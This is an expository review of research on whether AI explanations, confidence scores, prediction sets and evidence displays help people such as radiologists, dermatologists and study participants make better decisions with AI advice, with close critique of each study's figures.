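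Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, found no such benefit for 19 students who could already judge most answers without help. The students correctly judged 83.6% of a model's answers to maths problems without seeing its reasoning, and 80.9% with it. For larger comparisons, the researchers used other language models as judges, and gave right and wrong answers equal weight so that a judge couldn't score well by accepting everything. The most accurate models tended to give reasoning that was less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because their errors were harder to spot.

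Rewording the reasoning didn't help these judges, perhaps because a language model doesn't tire of reading long text as a person does. Adding information from outside the original response did help. For maths, Zhu and colleagues compared the solution with others the model had generated, and rewrote the reasoning to point out where the solutions differed. For factual questions, they added the results of an external fact-check.

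## Confidence, uncertainty and the persuasive effect of explanations

People who can't check an answer can still use it better if they know how likely it is to be wrong. Many models produce a *confidence score*, the probability the model gives to its own answer, which is a good guide if the model is well calibrated. A feature attribution might also suggest that a prediction is uncertain, for example when no input contributes much to it, but the person has to infer this from the chart. A fair test of whether explanations reveal a model's mistakes therefore compares them with the score alone.

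### Trusting the model at the right times

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, using eight facts such as age and occupation. Participants first answered alone and then chose between their own answer and the model's. Half also saw the model's confidence, expressed as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. The researchers chose equal numbers of cases from each level of confidence, so the set included many that were hard for the model. The model was right 75% of the time, and people alone were right 65% of the time.

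People who saw the model's confidence scores chose its answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, while people who didn't see the scores chose it about equally often whatever its confidence. The scores therefore helped people decide when to trust the model, but didn't make their final answers more accurate.

The likely reason is that the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for the participants. When the model was very confident, people usually agreed with it already, so they had few answers to change. When it was only 55% confident, following it was still the better choice for anyone who was right less than 55% of the time on such cases, and participants were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence. Telling some participants that they had a fact the model lacked, the person's marital status, made no significant difference.

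In a second experiment, nine people saw a SHAP chart instead of a score. Like the people who had seen only predictions, they chose the model's answer about equally often at every level of model confidence, and they were no more accurate. Nine people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but there was no sign that the charts conveyed the model's uncertainty.

### Beer, books and logic questions

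Bansal and colleagues ran a much larger test, in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. This gave people and the AI more room to correct each other, and participants couldn't do best just by copying the AI. The researchers recruited 1,626 people for three tasks and ended up with about 100 in each group. In two of the tasks, participants judged whether each of 50 reviews was favourable, with beer reviews in one task and book reviews in the other. In the third, they answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. In pilot studies, people working alone were right on 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the logic questions.

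One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The other assisted groups saw the same, plus one of three kinds of explanation:

- **The case for the AI's answer.** In a review, LIME highlighted the words that most supported it. For a logic question, people read an argument of at most two sentences, which the researchers had adapted from an exam guide or written themselves.
- **The case for the top two answers.** People saw the same kind of evidence for the AI's second choice as well.
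- **An adaptive explanation.** People saw the case for the second choice only when the AI's confidence was fairly low.

In the main study, people working alone were right about the beer reviews 82% of the time. Accuracy was 89% among people shown the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% among those who also saw highlights supporting that answer. In all three tasks, every assisted group did better than both the AI alone and people alone, but no type of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing just the AI's answer and confidence.

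The averages, which come from data that other researchers have since reanalysed, combine two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but, for beer reviews and logic questions, less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations made people more likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong. For book reviews, however, the highlights raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see its mistakes and had learned to be wary.

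Confidence scores alone could raise people's accuracy on beer reviews from 82% to 89%. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 it was more confident about, but on only 18 of the other 25. Someone who accepted the AI's answers to the first 25 beer reviews and judged the rest alone, with the usual 82% accuracy, would get 24 + 20.5 = 44.5 of the 50 right, or 89%. People who saw confidence scores achieved the same accuracy. Some participants described using a rule like this, most often with a confidence cut-off between 80% and 100%.

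The adaptive explanations were meant to encourage the same caution. People agreed with the AI less when it was unsure, but their accuracy didn't improve, because someone who doubts an answer still has to find the right one. People liked the adaptive explanations best when a human had picked the highlighted phrases. For beer reviews, 70% of those who saw this version found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but the first group was no more accurate.

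Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the AI. The researchers classified written comments from about 330 people who had seen explanations. Only 17 people mentioned using them to judge the AI's reasoning, while 29 mentioned using the highlights to read faster.

### A different result for logic questions

Newer language models can write much fuller arguments than the ones these participants read. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people LSAT questions along with ChatGPT-5's answers. They chose the questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten. One group saw explanations by ChatGPT-5 and another saw the expert explanations from Bansal and colleagues. The table shows how often people answered correctly.

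| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations raised both columns, so they must have helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Explanations that only persuaded people would have lowered the second column. An LSAT answer follows from a short passage, so a reader can check each step of a full argument against the text. An expert's two-sentence explanation may give the reader too little to check.

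Each group had only 20 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. The study also had no group working without the AI, so it can't establish complementary performance, although people with ChatGPT-5's explanations beat the AI's 60%.

Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit for visual puzzles, in which people worked out the missing panel of a pattern. In one study, 27 people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the answer but rose after the explanation. In a second study of 100 people, those who saw a language model's explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, while those who saw its probabilities corrected 37.5%. The differences between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

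### A short list of answers

A model's output can also show uncertainty by including several answers instead of one. A *prediction set* is a list of answers built to contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The usual method, *conformal prediction*, uses past cases to set the minimum probability an answer needs to be included.

Suppose a model gives probabilities for what a shadow on a radiograph might be, and a hospital has 99 past patients whose diagnoses it knows. For each patient, it looks up the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. It then finds the highest cut-off that at least 90 of the 99 probabilities reach, say 15%. For a new patient, the list includes every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 15%:

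| Patient | Tumour | Scar | Infection | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 5% | 3% | Tumour |
| B | 80% | 17% | 3% | Tumour, scar |
| C | 17% | 80% | 3% | Tumour, scar |

The method works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, because the cut-off comes from what happened to past patients. But it requires new patients to resemble past ones, and its 90% guarantee holds only on average across patients. The list could contain the true diagnosis for 95% of patients with common diseases but for far fewer of those with a rare disease.

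*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested such lists on three tasks: recognising objects in awkward photographs, naming the emotion in online comments, and classifying names in sentences. One group worked alone, another saw the model's three most likely answers, and another saw a conformal list. The researchers set the conformal lists to contain the true answer about as often as the lists of three did. In every task, people with conformal lists were more accurate than people with lists of three.

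Cresswell and colleagues conclude that people used the uncertainty shown by the length of the list. This may be part of the reason, but the conformal lists were also shorter, with an average of 1.7 answers for the photographs. Many must have contained only one answer, so people could see which answer the model ranked first. People couldn't see this in the lists of three because the researchers left out the order. No group saw the model's top answer with its confidence score, so we can't tell from the trial whether a list is better than a score.

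For an ideal reasoner, a list of possible diagnoses (a prediction set) is often less useful than calibrated probabilities. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that such a reasoner can use calibrated probabilities to find the best action, but that the best way to use a prediction set is not well defined. For example, if a biopsy is worthwhile when the risk of a tumour is above 50%, patient B should have one and patient C should not, but the physician sees the same list for both.

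### Limiting what people can choose

A list can help more if people have to choose from it. In a study of 2,751 people, *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) found that those who had to choose from the list did better than those who could ignore it. People who have to choose from the list don't need to judge when to trust the model, a judgement that explanations often fail to improve.

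The rule can do harm when the true answer isn't on the list, because someone who would have found it alone can no longer give it. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, describe a way to keep such cases below a chosen rate. Using answers from two earlier studies of people, they found that limiting this harm also limits the gain in accuracy.

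*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to a series of decisions. In the study, 1,600 people played a wildfire-fighting game on a map of 100 tiles. At each step, the player put out the fire on one burning tile, and the fire could then spread from the others. An AI trained on the game scored every burning tile, and the player could choose only tiles that scored close to the best one. The designers could adjust how close a score had to be, from allowing only the top-scoring tile to allowing every burning tile.

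Players did best when they had a little freedom. Their results, measured roughly by how many tiles caught fire, were then about 30% better than those of people playing without restrictions and 2.3% better than the AI's. The players saw no explanations. They saw the same map as the AI, so they probably gained by choosing well among tiles that the AI scored as nearly equal.

The improvement over the AI is small, and the researchers picked the best of many settings after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate it. The game is also much simpler than fighting a real fire. A physician would find it harder to accept a system that ruled out treatments, especially if the physician had information about the patient that the system lacked.

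### Explanations written to persuade

Language models can argue for a wrong answer as fluently as for a right one. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether more persuasive arguments lead to worse decisions. They asked 320 people to predict either whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. OpenAI's GPT-4o also predicted each case and was right about 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw only GPT-4o's predictions. The others also read a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, which appeared word by word to discourage skipping.

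Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, although the researchers had expected it to fall as the explanations became more persuasive. People with neutral explanations followed the AI more often than people who saw only predictions. Much of this increase came when the AI was wrong, which may be why following a fairly accurate model more often did not make people more accurate. People agreed with the AI less often when the explanations were extremely persuasive than when they were neutral, perhaps because the exaggerated language put them off. The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down, even though timing started only after the whole text had appeared.

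Marusich and colleagues also counted how many people in each group were right more often than the AI:

| What people saw | People who beat the AI |
|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 24 of 80 |
| Neutral explanation | 25 of 80 |
| Somewhat persuasive explanation | 18 of 80 |
| Extremely persuasive explanation | 19 of 80 |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance, so they are weak evidence that persuasive writing does harm. But no kind of explanation clearly increased the number of people who beat the AI. Even a careful reader also had little to check, because an income or exam result doesn't follow from the facts on the screen the way an LSAT answer follows from its passage.

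### How a language model explains a diagnosis

The strongest medical evidence in favour of written explanations comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients, each from a short description and at least one scan. The cases came from a series of puzzles in a medical journal, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of picking from options. One group worked without a language model. Three others each saw output from GPT-4, an older model, in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

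| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant, and it was significantly larger than the gain from either other format. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes.

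Their data on those mistakes don't fit this conclusion well. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same diagnosis 30% of the time. Those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation did so 25% to 31% of the time, depending on whether the few reasons it gave were correct. So the reasoning didn't make radiologists better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the lists did much worse, following a wrong first suggestion at least 63% of the time. A list of five diagnoses may look complete and discourage people from thinking of other diagnoses.

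Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning also came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned in steps. This could account for much of the 7-point difference between that group and the one that saw only a diagnosis. The step-by-step group still did best after the researchers adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right. But when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with the reasoning and 95.8% with the list, so the advantage disappeared. That comparison leaves out the cases where the formats differed most, so it doesn't prove that the reasoning was useless. The study makes a good case for asking a model to reason in steps, but it gives weaker evidence that radiologists benefit from reading them.

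### Whether people read the explanation

An explanation can't reveal an error to someone who doesn't read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. To catch people who weren't paying attention, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation to choose the wrong answer. They discovered by accident that many participants weren't reading the explanation, since 87% of those who had passed an ordinary attention test missed the instruction.

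This overstates how little people read, because the hidden instruction appeared in an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. People spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it agreed with them as when it disagreed. Some may have seen the strange instruction and ignored it. Still, people spent less than five seconds on the suggestion and its explanation in 44.8% of all cases.

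The researchers presented the same information about which facts mattered to the AI as coloured highlights, a bar chart or a text. When the AI disagreed with someone's first answer, the text raised the odds that they would switch to the AI's answer by a factor of about 6.5, and the bar chart by a factor of about 5. The highlights had no clear effect. Among people with no experience of AI, the text was very convincing but barely helped them tell whether the AI was right. Those who read it switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong.

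The content of an explanation can matter more to professionals. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients. Their doses differed from those chosen by a panel of three specialists by an average of 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the AI's recommended dose, and 0.89 with the recommended dose and an explanation of what had influenced it. The improvement from 1.01 to 0.89 wasn't statistically significant, and the clinicians saw the same patients each time, so practice may have helped. Their confidence rose from 7.18 out of 10 without AI to 7.79 with the recommendation and 8.49 with the explanation.

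For ten patients, the researchers then replaced the real explanations with faulty ones, which paired each fact about the patient with an effect that belonged to another fact. Experts confirmed that the faulty explanations made no medical sense, and the researchers did not tell the clinicians about the change. The benefit of the AI's help shrank and in some cases became a loss, especially for the less-experienced clinicians. If the clinicians had ignored the explanations, or valued them only for being there, the faulty ones would have done as well as the real ones.

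This shows that the clinicians took in at least some of what they read, but it doesn't show exactly how it hurt them. He and colleagues measured the benefit with a score that combines dosing accuracy and confidence. Clinicians who became less sure of the AI after reading a nonsensical explanation were reacting sensibly, but the score may count part of that reaction as harm. The less-experienced clinicians had also gained the most from the real explanations, and may have had the most to learn from an explanation while being the least equipped to recognise a bad one.

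### When persuasion is good for accuracy

If a model is more accurate than the people it advises, explanations that persuade them to follow it may improve their decisions, even if they learn nothing about when it is wrong. For a question with two possible answers, the effect is:

change in accuracy = p × a − (1 − p) × b

If an explanation makes people accept a model's right answers and its wrong answers more often by the same amount, their decisions become more accurate whenever the model is right more than half the time.

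Explanations often raise acceptance of the AI's right and wrong answers by different amounts, because people may already accept most of the right ones. In the beer experiment, the AI was right 84% of the time and people with confidence scores were right 89% of the time. Even if these people caught all of the AI's mistakes, they must have accepted at least 87% of its right answers, so an explanation could raise that share by at most 13 points. Because the AI was right about five times as often as it was wrong, each point of that increase would offset a rise of about five points in the share of mistakes people accepted, but the share of mistakes accepted had more room to rise.

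Persuasion also cannot make people more accurate than the model. If people in the beer experiment had accepted every answer from the model, their accuracy would have fallen from 89% to 84%. In the radiology study, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, so accepting all its answers would have helped them. Zhang and colleagues point to a similar experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%. Explanations made people more accurate there because they led people to accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong.

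If the aim is to have people accept every answer, a hospital or company could use the model's answers directly and get the same accuracy with less work. It would then need another reason to keep a person in the decision, such as a legal requirement. Bansal and colleagues find it troubling to meet such a requirement with explanations that merely soothe doctors into agreeing. A doctor who has learned to agree also can't protect patients if the model fails in a new way. In the pneumonia project, for example, the doctors were useful because the rule about asthma didn't convince them.

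One compromise is to use the model's answer when it is confident and ask a person only when it isn't. Cohen and colleagues calculated how this would have worked for their visual puzzles. They accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and otherwise used the answer of a participant who had seen the probabilities. This would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60% for the AI alone and 60.5% for those participants. It would have done better than the participants because it accepted more of the AI's right answers, though it also missed a few more of the AI's mistakes.

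The researchers worked this out afterwards from answers they already had, so it still needs a test on new people. The arrangement also depends on people doing better than the model when the model is unsure. In the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people did worse than the model even on those cases, so handing them over would have lowered accuracy. A hospital considering this arrangement would first have to compare its physicians with the model on the cases where the model is unsure.

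## Explanations built around what the decision-maker lacks

A hospital that compares its physicians with its model can also find out what the physicians tend to miss, and could design explanations to point it out. SHAP and LIME show what influenced the model, whether or not the physician already knows it. Several newer methods start instead from what the decision-maker lacks.

### Highlighting what people haven't used

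The complementary information value from earlier measures what information would add to the decisions people already make. Guo and colleagues turned it into a kind of explanation called ILIV-SHAP. It works like ordinary SHAP, but what it divides among the inputs is the value that the prediction adds to the person's own decision:

value added by the prediction = share of input 1 + … + share of input M

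The method calculates the shares using a hypothetical ideal reasoner who knows what the person decided and sees a prediction based on only some of the inputs. It calculates how much the reasoner's expected payoff changes when the prediction uses one more input, and averages these changes as SHAP does. An input that strongly affects the prediction can therefore get a low share if people's decisions already reflect it.

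Guo and colleagues tested the method on 421 people. Each person guessed the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, from six facts about each house, then saw a model's predictions and could revise the guesses. The researchers disguised two of the facts, the year of the last renovation and the quality of the materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", and changed their scales. Participants could see these numbers but had little idea what they meant.

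One model used all six facts and the other used only the four that participants could understand. The researchers added noise to the first model's inputs so that the two were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. But an ideal reasoner who knew people's guesses could have used the first model to cut the average error by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the second.

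Some participants saw a SHAP chart, some saw the same chart with the inputs that had high ILIV-SHAP scores highlighted, and some saw no explanation. With the first model, people's average error fell as follows:

| What people saw with the prediction | Fall in error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 6.0 | 5.5 to 6.4 |
| SHAP chart | 5.9 | 5.5 to 6.3 |
| SHAP chart with highlights | 6.9 | 6.5 to 7.4 |

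These falls exceed 4.6 points because the participants also had their own mistakes to correct, whereas the ideal reasoner starts by making the best possible use of people's first guesses.

The ordinary chart made no detectable difference, but the highlights added about a point. In one example, the display listed Feature Y first, although the number of fireplaces had moved the predicted price more than twice as much. A participant could infer from this that the model was using valuable information they couldn't interpret, which is a good reason to move closer to its prediction.

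With the second model, error fell by only 5.3 points when people saw the highlights. The average reduction across all three displays was 6.0 points, so at least one of the other displays reduced error more. Perhaps people who saw few highlights decided that the model provided little useful information and stayed closer to their own guesses.

Guo and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept because they built the gap in people's knowledge into the task. They could have closed much of that gap by telling participants what Feature X and Feature Y meant. The result shows that the method can point to a large, deliberate gap, but gaps in a hospital are likely to be smaller and harder to find.

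### Finding overlooked facts in a text

The missing fact is often in a long document that the person has no time to read closely. In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read a text and list the few findings that would improve on an existing recommendation. In their medical example, a vision model uses a chest X-ray to estimate the risk that the heart is working poorly, and that estimate serves as the recommendation. The language model reads the radiologist's report, where a useful finding might be that the heart looks enlarged.

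The training has four steps:

1. A language model lists the findings that appear in past reports and marks which reports contain each one.
2. A regression estimates the probability of disease from the recommendation and the findings.
3. For each past case, a program picks the smallest set of findings in the report that would most improve the decision, given what turned out to be true. If nothing helps enough, it picks none. The language model learns to produce the same lists.
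4. The language model then practises on its own and earns a reward in proportion to how much its list would improve the decision. A list that includes a finding absent from the report earns nothing.

The method uses the true outcomes only in training. On a new case, the language model receives only the report and the recommendation. This makes the test more realistic than the one by Guo and Spiess, whose algorithm apparently had access to the price of each house when it chose which features to show.

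Guo and colleagues then tested whether the findings help people. They asked 232 participants to judge whether conversations between people and chatbots were toxic, and counted the majority vote of a large pool of annotators as the right answer. Participants always saw the conversation and a recommendation, which was the judgement of one demographic group within that pool. Each participant worked through four sets of conversations with different help:

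| What people also saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 49.8% |
| Findings from a method that ignores the recommendation | 48.0% |
| Findings from ComplLLM | 60.9% |
| A prediction from a model trained on the right answers | 48.2% |

The predictions in the last row contained the most information about the right answer, but they didn't help. Guo and colleagues suggest that people may need such information in a form they can interpret. That is plausible for this task, where people could read the whole conversation and form their own opinion. The label "toxic" alone gives them little reason to change it, while a specific cue may draw their attention to something other people find offensive. It is less clear that this would happen with a diagnosis, since whether a patient's heart is failing is not a matter of opinion.

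For the medical task, the researchers interviewed a cardiologist and an internist about six cases instead of measuring their decisions. They thought most of the findings made medical sense. But in one case the list left out the patient's history of heart problems, which the cardiologist considered relevant. In another, the internist thought the findings might only repeat what the original prediction already implied. Both physicians were enthusiastic about using the system to help list the evidence for and against a diagnosis, as clinicians already do.

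The findings also helped another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, predict whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. It was right 76.6% of the time with the paper and the human reviews, and 78.9% with findings from those reviews added. An ideal reasoner would have gained nothing from the findings, so they must have helped by making the reviews easier to use.

The method drops findings that appear in too few texts, because it can't estimate their value reliably. This weakness matters especially in medicine, where a dropped finding could be a rare but serious sign of disease.

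### Answering the choice people would have made

When a physician expects one treatment and the model recommends another, the physician may mainly want to know why the expected treatment is worse. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, designed explanations to answer that question before the person asks it. They tested these explanations on a simpler task, in which participants chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person.

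Natalie, for example, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends pilates. An ordinary explanation would list every reason to choose pilates, including that it suits her fitness and her taste for indoor group activities. The contrastive explanation first presents resistance training as the choice many people would make. It then compares the two: resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

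To produce these explanations, the researchers fitted one scoring formula to a movement expert's choices and another with the same structure to laypeople's choices. The second formula predicts which exercise a typical person would pick. A program then compares the two exercises on each factor, such as intensity or flexibility:

difference = expert's weight for the factor × (fit of the AI's choice − fit of the likely human choice)

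The explanation mentions only the factors on which the exercises differ. A language model, GPT-4, puts it into prose and adds small facts the reader may need, such as that running is good for losing weight.

In the experiment, 628 participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with help, then another five alone. The researchers simulated an AI that was right on 71.4% of the questions, much more often than people working alone. The table shows participants' accuracy, adjusted for how well they did on the first five questions.

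| Type of help | Accuracy with help | Later accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a likely human choice | 56% | 47% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice | 57% | 43% |

People who had never had the AI's help scored 32% on the last five questions. Those who had seen contrasts with a likely human choice did significantly better than both this group and those who had seen ordinary explanations. The gain over ordinary explanations was eight percentage points, or less than half a question out of five. The last five questions came straight after the others, so they don't show whether people remembered what they had learned.

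The contrasts didn't improve the decisions people made while they had help. Everyone would have done better to copy the AI, and people followed its wrong recommendations 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. The design of the test may partly explain this. When the AI was wrong, it recommended the mistake laypeople were most likely to make and compared it with their next most likely mistake, so the explanation couldn't lead them to the right answer.

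The highlights in the house-price study helped people use a prediction, while the contrastive explanations taught people something about exercise that they could use without one. If that learning lasts, it may matter more to a physician who will see hundreds of similar patients.

### Evidence without a recommendation

A contrastive explanation still argues for the AI's answer. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects to this and compares two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you which decision is right and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.

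Miller proposes *evaluative AI*, which works like Prudence. In the main example, a physician examines a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The program narrows the list to three without ranking them, and the physician picks one to investigate, such as basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The program lists the lesion's colour, scarring and position on the back as evidence for this diagnosis, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against it. The physician can then investigate the other two the same way. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool of this kind for skin lesion images.

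The idea draws on research into how experts decide. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did not do much better. The best trainees quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it. An explanation that only supports a recommendation doesn't give decision-makers that kind of evidence.

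Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, put the idea to the test with 302 people, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The evidence came from a measure called *weight of evidence*:

weight of evidence = log(probability of the fact if the option is true / probability of the fact if it is false)

Suppose 60% of tumours have an irregular edge, compared with 20% of harmless shadows. An irregular edge then has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a tumour. A feature equally common in both has a weight of zero.

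One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence about it. The second saw the same evidence but wasn't told which price it referred to. The third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but no prediction.

| Measure | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence without the prediction | Evidence on every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with wrong predictions | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
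| Disagreed with right predictions | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Average time (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score measures how well people's stated confidence matched whether they were right. People who saw evidence on every option scored significantly better than the other groups and took no longer. But all three groups were still too sure of themselves, since they scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always stating 50% confidence in their answer.

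The trade-off between the two kinds of error also depends on how often the model is right. Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the model was right about half of them. Compared with people who saw a prediction, people who saw evidence on every option accepted about 21 percentage points fewer of the model's mistakes and 7 points fewer of its right answers. If these differences held for a better model, withholding the prediction would lower accuracy once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. This threshold assumes that everyone who rejected a mistake then found the right price, so the true threshold is probably lower.

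No group saw the model's probabilities for all three prices. Those probabilities would also have shown when two options were close, so the study can't establish whether people needed the evidence itself.

Le and colleagues asked another 95 people to explain their answers. Those with evidence on every option referred to the evidence more often than the others did, and some noticed that two prices had equally good support. But the evidence could also mislead them. For one house, it all favoured a medium price, and everyone who saw the full evidence chose medium, although the right answer was high. The model treats each fact as independent, which may make the evidence look stronger than it is when facts overlap, as a house's construction quality and kitchen quality might.

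Miller expects this kind of help to take more mental effort than a recommendation, and admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier. The house-price study found no increase in decision time, but its participants had only three options and six facts to consider. Miller recommends evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions where the person is accountable and has time to explore.

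### Reasons in a dermatologist's own terms

Dermatologists tell melanomas from harmless moles by looking for established visual signs. A heat map over a photograph shows which pixels influenced a model, but not which of these signs, if any, it found there. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) used a model that names the signs it finds and outlines where they appear. The model learned the signs from images marked up by dermatologists, and learned to diagnose from a larger set that also included unmarked images.

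In the study, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas. They first saw the images with only the model's diagnoses, then, at least two weeks later, with explanations as well. Their average balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

The difference is statistically significant but amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist. Everyone saw the explanations second, so some of the gain could come from having already seen the images. Chanda and colleagues consider this unlikely, because research in radiology suggests that physicians remember few of the images they have seen. Among the 25 dermatologists who took part on site, the rise from 84.0% to 86.3% was not significant, though the group was small.

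An earlier study with a similar model found no significant gain from adding explanations. Chanda and colleagues suggest that its explanations showed too much, because they included every sign the model had detected, even doubtful ones. The newer display showed only the sign the model was most confident about. If they are right, a short explanation in familiar terms is better than a complete one. But the newer model was also more accurate, and participants no longer had to rate their confidence and trust, so comparing the two studies can't show which change made the difference.

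The researchers also tracked where the dermatologists looked. Without explanations, their eyes stopped at an average of 19.6 points on the screen when they disagreed with the model and 14.2 when they agreed. With explanations, the averages were 22.7 and 16.7. The dermatologists therefore looked harder at disagreements whether or not they saw explanations.

In the 753 diagnoses in this analysis, dermatologists agreed with the model 87.4% of the time with explanations and 85.5% without them. Some of the improvement in accuracy may therefore have come from following a fairly accurate model more often. Experience made no detectable difference to how much a dermatologist gained.

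### Information about a second goal

People can also lack information about a goal other than getting each case right. A parole board may want its decisions to be accurate and its mistakes to fall equally on Black and white candidates. A model's prediction about one candidate gives the board no information about the second goal.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* tested a chart that shows how strongly a model is biased, which racial group the bias harms, and how much each input contributes to it. For a real model, a program could measure an input's contribution by shuffling its values among the candidates and checking how much the bias changes:

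contribution to bias = model's bias − average bias after shuffling the input

The study simulated both the charts and the recommendations. The recommendations were right half the time, and the bias figures were randomly generated, so neither could help participants predict who would reoffend. The 48 non-expert participants decided whether to grant parole to candidates, whose profiles were based on real criminal records. The researchers had matched the records so that race and sex were unrelated to reoffending.

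The gap between each participant's accuracy for Black candidates and for white candidates averaged 26.6 percentage points when people decided alone, 16.7 with recommendations, and 11.1 with recommendations and fairness charts. The accuracy gap between male and female candidates shrank similarly. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%, and people found the version with charts the hardest to use.

This looks like a large improvement in fairness, but participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts. In a short series, a few lucky or unlucky guesses can create a large gap. Someone with a 60% chance of being right about every candidate, whatever their race, would show these average gaps by chance:

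| Type of help | Decisions | Observed racial gap | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 26.6 | 27 |
| Recommendation | 16 | 16.7 | 19 |
| Recommendation and fairness chart | 32 | 11.1 | 14 |

The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the different numbers of decisions would have no significant effect, but the calculation above suggests these differences could explain the whole pattern. A fair test would give everyone the same number of decisions with each kind of help.

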